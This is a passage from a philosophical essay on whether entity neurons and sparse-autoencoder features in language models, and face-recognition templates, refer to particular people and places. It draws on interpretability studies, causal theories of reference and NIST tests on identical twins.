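where the mean and standard deviation are over the phrases about the entity, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if its activation is far from its usual level and nearly the same for every phrase. The candidate for Obama was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. For 99 per cent of the entities, the candidate was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers (the count starts at 0), where other research suggests that models combine the pieces of a name.

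Yona and colleagues list as a limitation that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make the choice of neuron unstable. Suppose one neuron has *z* values of 10 and 11 on the two prompts, and another has 2 and 2.01. The first neuron's score is 10.5² / 0.5, or about 220. The second neuron's score is 2.005² / 0.005, or about 804, so it ranks higher despite its much weaker response. Qwen2.5-7B has about half a million of these neurons, and some will have almost equal values by chance.

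The score also doesn't compare the entity with any other entity. A neuron that responded equally to every American president could have the highest score for Obama. The general prompts don't rule this out, because they are phrases such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, which here is "in" rather than part of a name. Few entities shared a candidate neuron, though Troy and Helen of Troy did. This suggests that most of the neurons are not so general. But a neuron that ranks first for Obama might still respond strongly to other people, so the search by itself doesn't show that the neuron meets Evans's requirement.

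### Suppressing the neuron

To find out what the neurons do, Yona and colleagues multiplied a candidate neuron's activation by a number α while the model recalled facts. A value of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the neuron's contribution, and −3 reverses and triples it. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance, and used its performance with unfamiliar names as a baseline.

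When α was −3, recall fell from 1.0 to 0.123 for facts about Obama, but only to 0.996 for facts about Donald Trump. The model could still continue the text fluently. So the neuron's effect discriminates between Obama and Trump, which the search alone had not established.

Trump is a useful comparison because he has also been president. If the neuron were necessary for recalling facts about any president, suppressing it would have affected what the model recalls about Trump too. But Trump is the only comparison that Yona and colleagues report for the Obama neuron. Suppressing it might also affect what the model recalls about Michelle Obama, Joe Biden or Obama's father, Barack Obama senior. These would be more important tests for Evans's purposes, because the model is more likely to confuse Obama with his father than with Trump.

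A value of −3 is also more drastic than a value of 0, because it reverses the neuron's contribution to later layers instead of removing it. The drop to 0.123 shows that the neuron can disrupt recall about Obama, but performance at 0 is better evidence of how much the model normally relies on it.

Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed an automatic version of this check. In these cases, suppression substantially reduced recall about the entity without making the model break down in general. Only 26 of the 48 candidates for people passed, including those for Obama and Abraham Lincoln but not those for George Washington or Mark Twain. The model can presumably still refer to Washington. Its information about him may depend on several neurons, or the stability score may have picked the wrong one.

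### Injecting the neuron's activation

Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating the right neuron could make the model recall facts about an entity that the text did not name. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At X, they set the activations in the neuron's layer to their average over many entities, so that the model had something like an entity but no particular one. They then changed the activation of the Obama neuron alone, from its average value *m* towards and often far beyond its usual value *v* for Obama:

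$$m+\alpha(v-m)$$

Here α is the strength of the injection. For example, if *m* is 1 and *v* is 3, a strength of 8 gives an activation of 17. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the five to which the model assigned the highest probabilities.

There were 262 questions for the 131 neurons that had passed the suppression check. The model answered 109 of them correctly when they contained the real name, and the researchers used only these. Injecting the neuron for the right entity recovered 63.3 per cent of the 109 answers. Injecting a neuron for a different entity recovered 1.8 per cent, as did using the average activations with no injection. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using the top five neurons raised this to only 42.

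Yona and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may be somewhat optimistic, because they tried strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity. Still, the result is better evidence than steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature. That mainly made the model talk about the bridge, and a system can produce a name without being able to answer questions about what it names.

Alternatively, the neuron might only make words that often occur near "Obama" more likely. A question about a spouse already favours people's names, so the combination could put "Michelle" among the top five answers without the model retrieving the fact that she is married to him. Yona and colleagues mention this kind of word association as a possible problem, since they mostly looked at the first token of an answer. Testing longer answers and a wider range of questions would help rule it out.

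The contrast between the right and wrong neurons matters for Evans's requirement because it covers many entities, not just Obama and Trump. It shows that the neurons generally have different effects, but not that any of them distinguishes an entity from its closest look-alike or namesake.

Evans's notion of a dominant source left open which information belongs to a feature, and injection helps a causal-origin account answer that question. A natural answer is whatever the model can recall when the neuron is active but not when researchers suppress it. For the Obama neuron, this would include facts such as whom he married. People wrote about these facts because of what Obama did, so he is the dominant source of the information. On this account, the neuron could be about the president even if it also responded to his father, as long as little of the information came from the father.

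But none of the experiments traces the information back to the training text, and they leave out the cases on which the two accounts differ most, such as Kripke's man, who knows almost nothing about Feynman, and Martha, who has only false information about Obama. Yona and colleagues chose popular entities and injected neurons only for questions the model could already answer. If a model had learned only one falsehood about an obscure person, a neuron for that person would fail the injection test, but a causal-origin account might still imply that the neuron was about that person.

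### One entity under several names

Yona and colleagues repeated the search with different versions of some names. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. The FBI's abbreviation and full name also shared a neuron, and so did the names for Paris in several languages and scripts. The neurons therefore don't respond only to a particular string of letters.

This matters most for Millikan's weaker version of Russell's Principle, which requires an ability to recognise when two thoughts are about the same thing. A neuron that responds to both "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" could be part of such an ability. On Kripke's account, the two names belong to separate chains of speakers that lead back to the same organisation. A neuron that combines information from both names has a single source only because both chains start with that organisation.

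But the tests show only that the model treats different names for one object alike, without showing that it distinguishes between objects that share a name. A neuron that responded to every use of "Barack Obama", whether the text was about the president or his father, would still pass the misspelling test.

### Weaker results in other models

Ordinary further training had little effect on the neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama, kept the same candidate neuron. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, also had candidates in early layers, but suppressing and injecting them had less consistent effects. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in that model, so the researchers also compared London with Paris, which showed a clearer difference.

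Models from other developers did worse, as this table of Yona and colleagues' results shows. To pass the injection check, the neurons had to make the right answer sufficiently likely and do better than both the wrong neurons and no injection.

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression check, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed the injection check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
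| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing the neuron for one entity also harmed recall about the comparison entity. Across the four models from other developers, the search led to the same neuron for only 30 to 50 per cent of the alternative names.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the difference might come from the models' training data, and they note that searching for single neurons can miss information spread over many. Llama-3.1-8B can presumably answer questions about Obama too. If its words or internal states can be about him, this can't depend on having one neuron for him. An entity cell is at most one kind of vehicle for content about a particular person. Suppressing it may show how one model stores that content, but another model may have the content without such a cell.

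### Features for known and unknown entities

Some features affect what a model says about Obama without being about him. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

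For each feature, they calculated the share of known entities and the share of unknown entities on which it was active, and subtracted the second from the first. They then looked for features with a large difference in all four categories. One feature was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, an invented film, "20 Angry Men", and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

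These features affected the models' answers. In the smaller model, turning up the feature for unknown entities made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the feature for known entities had a weaker, opposite effect. The unmodified model declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, but it invented facts about him when this feature was turned up.

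The feature for known entities discriminates very well between LeBron James and Wilson Brown. But it is also active on San Francisco, so its activation doesn't identify which known entity the text is about. The model has to get that information from elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, first combine the pieces of a name at its last token. Later heads extract facts from that token, and the feature for unknown entities reduces their attention to the name.

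A causal-origin account also implies that the feature for known entities is not about LeBron James in particular. The feature presumably developed from text about a huge number of people, places and works, so none of them is its dominant source.

The feature registers something closer to familiarity. Abid (2023), in *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition*, regards familiarity as a type of recognition, so if you pass someone in the street and register that you have seen them before, you have recognised them, even if you can't remember where or when. Evans requires more. According to Sainsbury, he describes recognition as "re-identification as something previously encountered", and the man on the mountainside must be able to pick out the sheep that coughed from the rest of the flock. If every sheep looked familiar to him, familiarity would not help him find the right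 one.

The disagreement matters less for features than for people. In Abid's example, you can see the person in the street, so your perception determines whom the feeling of familiarity is about. A feature for known entities likewise depends on other parts of the model to specify the entity. Abid also treats recognition as an ability of a whole subject, so on that view the feature would at most contribute to the model's ability to recognise LeBron James.

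It can be hard to say whether a misspelled name counts as familiar. "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown entities in Gemma 2, whereas most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the usual neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. Kripke's account implies that "Joordan" still refers to the basketball player if the writer meant to use his name and misspelled it, but refers to another man if the writer was using that man's correctly spelled name. The letters are the same in both cases, so a model can only tell them apart from the context.

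Waydo and colleagues acknowledged that the celebrity neurons in the brain might signal that a picture is familiar or recent rather than whom it shows. The Obama neuron could similarly be a switch that marks only Obama as familiar, since suppressing it made the model treat him more like someone it had never heard of. The injection results count against this, because marking X as familiar would not tell the model whose spouse to name. When Ferrando and colleagues made Wilson Brown seem familiar to their model, it made up an answer.

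## One neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy: features shared by several candidates

Yona and colleagues don't report whether the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B also responds to Obama's father. They do list the top neuron for each of their 200 entities, and in three pairs both entities have the same one. Troy and Helen of Troy share neuron 17,460 in layer 2, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share neuron 10,473 in layer 2, and Japan and the Empire of Japan share neuron 7,726 in layer 1. Yona and colleagues draw no conclusions about reference from these overlaps, so what I say about reference here is my own reading.

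Coincidence is unlikely to explain the shared neurons. Two hundred entities form 19,900 pairs, and the model's first six layers, which contain nearly all the top neurons, have roughly 110,000 neurons. If the search had picked neurons from those layers at random, we would expect about 0.2 shared pairs, and the names in each pair would probably be unrelated.

The table compares the three pairs with four others from the list that one might have expected to share a neuron.

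| Pair | Same last word? | Same top neuron? | Which passed the suppression check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troy, Helen of Troy | Yes | Yes | Troy |
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Mexico, New Mexico | Yes | No | New Mexico |
| Rome, Roman Republic | No | No | Rome |
| China, Republic of China 1912–1949 | No | No | Neither |
| Jesus, Jesus in Islam | No | No | Both |

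### Does a shared word explain the overlap?

For "Helen of Troy", Yona and colleagues looked only at the last token, "Troy", and the neuron they found might respond only to that word. This would fit the table, where related entities share a neuron only if their names end in the same word. But ending in the same word isn't enough for two names to share a neuron, because Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

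The suppression check also suggests that the neuron has more to do with Troy than with Helen. Troy passed and Helen of Troy failed, presumably because suppressing the neuron had too little effect on what the model could recall about her. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid both passed, so the neuron they share affects recall about the club as well as the city. This could still be due to the word "Madrid" in both names, or the model might use information about the city, such as its country, to answer questions about the club.

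Researchers could separate the word from the entity by measuring the neuron's activation on "my cousin Troy", which has the word but not the city, and on "Ilium", another name for the city. If the neuron responds to the cousin and not to Ilium, the shared word explains why it responds to both Troy and Helen of Troy. If it responds to Ilium and to "Helen of Sparta", but not to the cousin, it has something to do with the legend.

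For Madrid, researchers could compare "Real Madrid", the name of a rival club, with "Atleti", a nickname for Atlético. They should also repeat the suppression check with questions that call the club "Atleti". If suppressing the neuron still impaired recall, the word "Madrid" in the question could not be the reason.

### Why a shared neuron need not mean confusion

The search ranks neurons separately for each entity, so the same neuron can come first for both Troy and Helen of Troy while always responding twice as strongly to one of them. Finding the same neuron for both therefore doesn't show that it fails to discriminate between them, let alone that the model mixes them up.

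Other neurons can also distinguish between candidates that share a neuron. Suppose one neuron responds to Troy and Helen, and another responds to Helen and her husband Menelaus. Neither neuron is specific to Helen, but of the three, only she activates both. Rhee expects this sort of overlap in a network of limited size, and expects the context to determine which entity's profile the model uses.

The rest of the name remains available too. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name a model stores at the name's last token. Given only the internal state at that token and a trained prompt asking for the whole name, the best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly. When a model also had access to the original text, the figure rose to 93 per cent.

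So the last token often carries much information about the entity, but models don't generally store the whole name there. Even if Qwen2.5-7B were in exactly the same state at "Troy" in both names, which is unlikely, its later layers could still attend to "Helen".

Internal states can also look alike and still have different effects. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words with two meanings, such as "bear" and "mouse", in three models, including the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The internal states for the two meanings differed most in the middle layers and became more similar towards the end, but the models' next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. When the researchers moved a late-layer state from one sentence to the other, the prediction changed accordingly, so the small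 remaining difference between the states was enough to change the prediction.

These were common words rather than names, but a small difference in the Madrid neuron's activation could also affect what the model predicts about the city and the club.

### Japan and the qua problem

Japan and the Empire of Japan raise a different problem because, unlike Madrid and a football club, they are not separate things. The empire was Japan from 1868 to 1947, or at least a state that governed the same country in those years. Text about the empire is therefore also text about Japan, so the information in the neuron often came from both.

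Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as". Someone who names a baby is in contact with the baby, but also with its face, the first week of its life, and a member of the human species. The causal connection is the same in each case, so it can't explain why the name refers to the baby.

Whether a feature is about a baby or its face is a different question from why the Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge and not a guidebook. The baby and its face are at the same point in the causal chain, unlike the bridge and the guidebook.

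Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend a causal account of names, accept that causation alone doesn't determine what a name refers to. They suggest that the person who gives the name also has to think of its bearer as a certain general sort of thing, such as an animal. A neuron can't think of anything as a country rather than a period of its history, so something else has to determine which of the two the neuron is about.

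The neuron's effects might be enough to settle whether it is about Japan or the Empire of Japan. Japan joined the United Nations in 1956, after the empire had ended. If suppressing the neuron impaired the model's recall of this fact as well as facts about the nineteenth century, that would count in favour of Japan as a whole, whereas if it affected only facts from the period of the empire, that would count in favour of the empire. Questions about the annexation of Korea in 1910 wouldn't help, since both Japan and the empire annexed it. Yona and colleagues used only two questions per entity, so the fact that Japan and the empire both passed the check doesn't settle the matter.

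Evans has an advantage in this case. A thinker who knows what distinguishes an object from all other things of its kind must know what kind of thing it is, and so whether it can outlast the empire. But a causal-origin account could require only that the neuron treat its object as a country, without having to distinguish that country from every look-alike.

Neither account rules out every candidate. One that remains is Japan up to the date when the training text ends. The text originates in that candidate just as much as in Japan, and it contains no fact that is true of only one of them, except perhaps predictions that Japan will continue to exist. No list of facts about the past will therefore show that the neuron is about Japan. People are in much the same position with everything they have learned about Japan, and nobody concludes that they are thinking only of its past. We assume they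 are thinking about the country itself because they use what they know to form expectations about it, and a model can do something similar when it predicts what Japan will do next year.

### Names with many bearers

Georgia is the name of both a country and an American state, and many people are called Paul or Peter. Yona and colleagues found one neuron for each of these three names, and all three passed the suppression check.

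The search could not have shown which Georgia the neuron is about. Qwen2.5-7B processes text from left to right, so in a phrase such as "The origin of Georgia", its activations at the last word depend only on that word and the three before it. Those four words don't indicate whether Georgia is the country or the US state. The suppression check used two questions, which can't show that the neuron affects facts about one Georgia but not the other.

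Other models do separate the two Georgias once they have more context. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, had five models read each sentence twice and recorded the internal state at the second occurrence of a name, so that words following the name could affect it. In Llama-2 7B, the states for the two Georgias were mixed at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8. The model's overall score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 between these layers, on a scale where 1 would mean that each entity's states form their own cluster.

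The Georgia neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 1. If that model works in a similar way, the neuron may respond to the name before the model resolves who or what the name refers to.

Sakata and colleagues first compressed the models' states with a method that looks for directions separating the labelled entities, so their scores show only that the states contain enough information to tell the entities apart. To test whether the model uses that information, they asked Llama-2 13B which of two entities, such as San Diego or San Francisco, X stood for, and inserted the state for one of them into the question. The model chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

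They also point out that the test can detect a model confusing Barack Obama with Michelle Obama only if both are in the data. The search for celebrity neurons was limited in the same way by the pictures patients were shown.

A model's ability to tell namesakes apart depends heavily on what the text provides. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five systems whether pairs of names from records of the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five pairs consisted of identical names for different people, including two called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the systems got none of the 25 decisions right, which is unsurprising because identical names contain nothing to distinguish their bearers. Given historical evidence about each person as well, they got 24 right and declined to answer the other.

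Qwen3-8B correctly distinguished ten pairs of people from their descriptions alone, but wrongly treated each pair as one person when Chen and Zhang put the shared names back. The descriptions still contained enough information to tell the people apart, so a shared name can stop the model from making a distinction it would otherwise make.

Models tend to give a name a default reading when it appears without context. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, a 2024 study of ambiguous names such as "Apple", models answered 85.4 per cent of questions correctly when the question required their default reading. With a hint, as in "company Apple", this rose to 99 per cent. A neuron that responds to every use of a name might therefore still help the model retrieve facts about one bearer more than about the others.

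Larger models can keep many namesakes apart with outside help. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, repeatedly asked GPT-5.1 for facts and collected them in a database. They gave each entity an identification number and a short description, so that a question about Munich could specify either the capital of Bavaria or Steven Spielberg's film. The database contained 131,990 entities that shared 41,275 names. "Faculty of Law" occurred more than 300 times, once for each university. The researchers checked 100 pairs of entities with the same name and found that the two entities were different things in every pair.

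The results of Sakata and colleagues suggest that language models can form separate internal states for namesakes, even though nothing in the training text marks two uses of "Munich" as uses of different names. Hu and colleagues say that language models have no native representation of entities, because they learn from strings of letters without identification numbers. But their own database depends to some extent on models separating namesakes, because a description of the film would be useless if the model could not connect it with facts about the film.

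### One feature, two sources

A feature that responds to several namesakes may also have developed from text about all of them. In an invented example, a model has a neuron that is equally active for a geologist and a footballer, both called John Marsh. Text about the geologist accounts for 70 per cent of training's influence on the neuron, and text about the footballer accounts for 30 per cent. There are at least four possible verdicts on what the neuron is about.

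| Verdict | Reason | Is the neuron's response to the footballer an error? |
|---|---|---|
| The geologist | He is the dominant source. | Yes |
| Both men | Both contributed a substantial share. | No |
| Neither man | The neuron doesn't discriminate between them. | No |
| No determinate referent | The facts don't settle which man it is. | There is no definite answer. |

The geologist is the natural choice if we use the idea that explained how "Madagascar" came to name an island. But his majority might be much smaller. If another few thousand match reports entered the training text, the footballer's share could rise from 49 to 51 per cent. The neuron would then be about him instead, although it would respond to the same texts and have almost the same effects. Evans didn't simply count pieces of information, so he could say that a narrow majority isn't enough for dominance, but he would then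 need one of the other verdicts for such cases.

The photograph model suggests that the neuron is about both men, since a double exposure is a photograph of both people who stood in front of the camera. This is plausible as an account of the information the neuron carries, but it doesn't give the neuron singular content. If the neuron is about the pair, it isn't about one particular object. If it is about the geologist on some occasions and the footballer on others, the occasion determines the referent, as it does when two people share a name.

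Evans's account in *The Varieties of Reference* would imply that the neuron is about neither man. The neuron is like his example of a man who saw two identical steel balls and remembers both, except that here one ball made a stronger impression. That doesn't help the man tell the balls apart. The neuron might still have another kind of content, such as "someone called John Marsh", which would be true of both men.

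There may also be no fact of the matter about which man the neuron is about. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Isaac Newton's word "mass" partially referred to each of two quantities that the theory of relativity distinguishes. On Field's view, a sentence with such a word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. If both John Marshes were born in Leeds, a state of the model that combined the neuron with "born in Leeds" would be accurate. If only the footballer was born there, it would be neither accurate nor inaccurate. This view differs from the verdict that the neuron is about neither man, which makes the claim that it is about the geologist false.

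I think the right verdict depends on what the 70 per cent measures. Text can influence when a neuron is active or what the model recalls when it is, and the shares may differ. Suppose researchers inject the neuron's activation into questions about X, as Yona and colleagues did for Obama. If the model gives the geologist's birthplace, employer and spouse, the geologist is the dominant source of the information the neuron makes available, even if match reports did a lot to make the neuron respond to the name. If the model gives the geologist's birthplace and the footballer's spouse, the neuron makes a mixture available, and it seems arbitrary to choose one man because he supplied most of it.

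A third possibility is that the injection has little effect on its own, and the model recalls facts about one man or the other only when the context specifies which. The neuron would then work like an ambiguous name, and the best verdict would be that it is about neither man, though the model as a whole could still think or talk about each of them.

### Measuring where a feature came from

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular training texts. The most direct method is to remove a text, train the model again and see what changes. This takes an enormous amount of computation because the result also varies randomly between training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, an old model with about 124 million parameters.

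Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted them to single neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features. Let *f* be a measure of how a unit behaves, such as a neuron's average activation on text about John Marsh, and let *L*(*z*) be the model's prediction error on a training text *z*. The estimated influence of *z* is

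$$I(z)=-\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla f$$

The gradients ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*f* measure how the error and the unit's behaviour would change if we slightly altered each of the unit's parameters. *H* describes the curvature of the training error, which determines how far a text can move the parameters. A text has a large positive influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that increases *f*.

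In principle, we could add up the influence of all the texts about the geologist and do the same for the footballer. But influence can be negative, so there is more than one way to turn the scores into shares. In another invented example, texts about the geologist contribute +80 and −10, and texts about the footballer contribute +70 and −40. The net totals are 70 and 30, so the geologist is clearly the dominant source. If we count only positive influence, the geologist's share is 80 out of 150, or 53 per cent. Evans's account gives no basis for choosing between these calculations.

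Chen and colleagues tested their method by retraining small models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and studying attention heads that copy patterns from earlier in a text. These heads developed more slowly when the researchers removed the most influential texts, which made up at most a tenth of the training data they examined, and faster when they duplicated those texts. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect.

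So the method can identify texts that matter. But the altered models eventually reached similar levels, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the heads depend on the training text as a whole. They gave only preliminary examples for sparse autoencoder features and didn't retrain any model to check a neuron for a person or place. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach from single units to behaviour that depends on several features, which would help if a model's information about John Marsh isn't all in one neuron.

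Influence functions have done less well in tests on facts about particular entities. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. They removed every sentence that mentioned both entities from the training data, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest. For facts that only the original model had learned, influence functions should have ranked the removed sentences highly. But at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities. In a model trained on Wikipedia, most of the sentences that one method ranked highest mentioned only one of the two, such as Paris without France.

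This is a serious problem for namesakes. A sentence that contains "John Marsh" and little else may get a high score even if it doesn't identify which man it is about. Removing the sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so the model could often get a fact right from indirect evidence. Some of a model's output about the geologist may therefore come from text about other geologists.

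In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When only one document stated each fact, the attribution method TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, it found less than 10 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced its success to almost nothing. Real people often appear in thousands of documents, and text about a namesake is irrelevant but resembles the question.

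Simple word matching did much better in this test because each fact involved distinctive words, but it could not tell two John Marshes apart by name.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the usual measure of prediction error. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*. Other things being equal, a word that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence counts for a fiftieth as much as one it predicts with 50 per cent confidence. If the model predicts the details of the geologist's life with near certainty and those of the footballer's less confidently, the standard method could make the footballer look like the more important source. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of the right documents that various methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage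 points.

Even the improved methods only rank documents and don't reliably measure how much each person contributed. Influence functions can miss the combined effect of a group of texts, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, and a share of 70 per cent describes that combined effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing texts or giving them more weight.

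I doubt anyone could currently tell whether the Georgia neuron's share is 70 per cent or 50 per cent. Alibaba hasn't published the text it trained Qwen2.5-7B on, so outsiders can't even try. OLMo-7B would be a better choice because its developers have published its training text, although Yona and colleagues found fewer working entity cells in that model.

A more promising experiment would follow Yu and colleagues in using invented people. Researchers could train a model on 700 documents about one John Marsh and 300 about another, then vary the proportions and see how the resulting neuron responds and which man's facts it helps the model recall. The neuron's main source would change from one man to the other near 50 per cent. If its effects changed only gradually around that point, the network's behaviour would give us no reason to say that the neuron's referent switches there.

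## A face template and an identical twin

Nobody can yet measure how much of a neuron's information comes from each of two namesakes. In face recognition, though, we usually know where the information comes from. The system stores a pattern of activations from a photograph of each person it has to recognise. But if that person has an identical twin, the system will almost certainly accept the twin as that person too.

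### From photograph to template

Suppose Anna joins a gym with a face scanner at the door. She has an identical twin, Beth, who is not a member. The scanner would work in the way that Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes for such systems in general:

1. The gym takes an enrolment photograph of Anna.
2. Software finds and aligns the face, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. This list is the template.
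3. When somebody comes to the door, a camera takes a new photograph, and the same network turns it into another list.
4. The system calculates how similar the two lists are and declares a match if the result reaches a threshold *T*.

Many systems treat the lists as vectors and use the angle between them. If *u* is Anna's template and *v* comes from the new photograph, the similarity is

$$s=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

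This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The owner of the system chooses the threshold *T*. Raising it keeps out more strangers but also turns away more members.

No single number in the template stands for Anna, but the whole pattern is a direction in the network's activations. The similarity *s* measures how strongly a new face activates that direction, and a strong enough activation opens the door. The template therefore fits the definition of a feature and affects what the system does. It is also a cleaner test than the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because we know where it came from. The developers trained the network on photographs of other people, but whatever is specific to Anna in the template comes from her enrolment photograph.

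### How often the scanner would accept Beth

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Grother works, evaluates face recognition algorithms from companies and universities. Its report on twins, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022), covers tests of prototypes that developers submitted between 2019 and February 2022. The tests used 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the pairs posed for high-quality portraits at the Twins Days festivals between 2010 and 2018. The other 152 pairs came from US travel and immigration records. Many of the photographs in those records are poor webcam shots, and nobody had recorded which of the twins were identical.

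They set each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm would wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of mugshots of different people of the same sex. The table gives the results for five of the most accurate algorithms on the festival portraits.

| Two photographs of | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex (mugshots) | 0.01% (fixed by the threshold) |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9–16.2% |
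| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3–84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

The figures for twins of different sexes are the least certain because they come from only about 100 photographs. Weak algorithms do not explain the result for identical twins. At the same threshold, these five algorithms failed to match only about 0.2 per cent of pairs of mugshots showing the same person, and algorithms that did better on mugshots did no better on twins. A few others accepted fewer identical twins, but they also failed to match photographs of the same person. Similarity fell somewhat with age, though usually not enough to bring older twins below the threshold.

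Developers still have not solved the problem. NIST now separately tests whether algorithms can tell people from their twins, and in June 2026 Grother still listed twins as an exception to the claim that a good algorithm with good pictures will always find the right person. A month later, The Daily Dot's *Twin Says Gym Facial Recognition Mistakes Her for Sister* (2026) reported on a viral video in which a woman says she gets into a gym using her identical twin's face profile.

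### What the threshold hides

Vectors can contain information about which twin is which even when the false match rate is 99.6 per cent. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.4, four new photographs of Anna have similarities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 to her template, and four of Beth have 0.82, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.65. The scanner accepts all eight. But Anna's photograph is more similar to the template than Beth's in 12 of the 16 possible pairings, so the template scores 0.75 on the measure of discrimination introduced at the start, where 0.5 is chance.

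Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, found roughly this situation. They collected 12 pictures of each person in 80 pairs of celebrity twins and tested whether 12 versions of current face recognition networks could tell if two pictures showed one person or both twins. Half of the picture pairs showed one person, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The networks were right 73 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with at least 97 per cent on standard tests. These results are much better than those in NIST's evaluation because Zang and colleagues chose the threshold using other pairs of twins instead of unrelated people. A gym could not simply do the same, because a threshold high enough to keep out twins would, according to Hanaoka and colleagues, also reject far too many genuine users.

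Accuracy varied widely around the average. The best network scored at least 90 per cent on 17 of the 80 pairs and below 60 per cent on seven.

People often tell twins apart by moles and freckles, and 43 of the 80 pairs had a mark that would have helped. The networks seem not to use these marks. When Zang and colleagues edited out the mark below the actress Tamera Mowry's left eye, the vectors for her pictures hardly changed. The network separated her from her sister Tia fairly well, so it must have used something else. One likely reason marks matter so little is that identical twins make up well under 1 per cent of the people in the training data, so learning such details helps the network little. Another is that developers usually flip some training pictures from left to right, which makes the position of a mark useless. Retraining a network without flipped pictures raised its accuracy to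 78.6 per cent, but the improvement was not significant.

Methods built for twins can do better. Zang and colleagues cite a system by Brahmbhatt and colleagues that detects skin marks and compares their types and positions. It reached 96 per cent, but on only 319 pictures, the best available one of each person. *AHAN* (2026) proposes a network designed for identical twins, but its survey of earlier work concludes that no method fully solves the problem in all conditions. Training an ordinary network on enough twins might also help. Zang and colleagues estimate that this could take 60,000 to 200,000 pairs, far more than anyone is likely to find. They also asked the chatbot Grok to invent a pair, but its pictures were not a usable substitute.

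In *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022), a network did better than nearly all of the 87 students, but Grother thinks people may still have the advantage if the pictures are good enough.

So whether the system can discriminate between twins depends on the pair, and on whether we judge by the vectors or by whether the door opens. The philosophical question is clearest for twins the system cannot discriminate between by either test, so let Anna and Beth be such a pair.

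### Is the template about Anna?

On the photograph model it is, because Anna was in front of the camera. Beth's existence makes no difference.

Russell's Principle, taken strictly, gives the opposite answer. The system would have to distinguish Anna from everyone else, and it cannot distinguish her from Beth. It also has no other way to single Anna out. Her mother does, since she could mistake a photograph of Anna for one of Beth and still know which daughter lives in Leeds.

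But if the principle is this strict, Anna's template would fail to be about her even without Beth. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, it would match some 400,000 unrelated women around the world. The same is true of everybody else's template, so no template would be about anyone.

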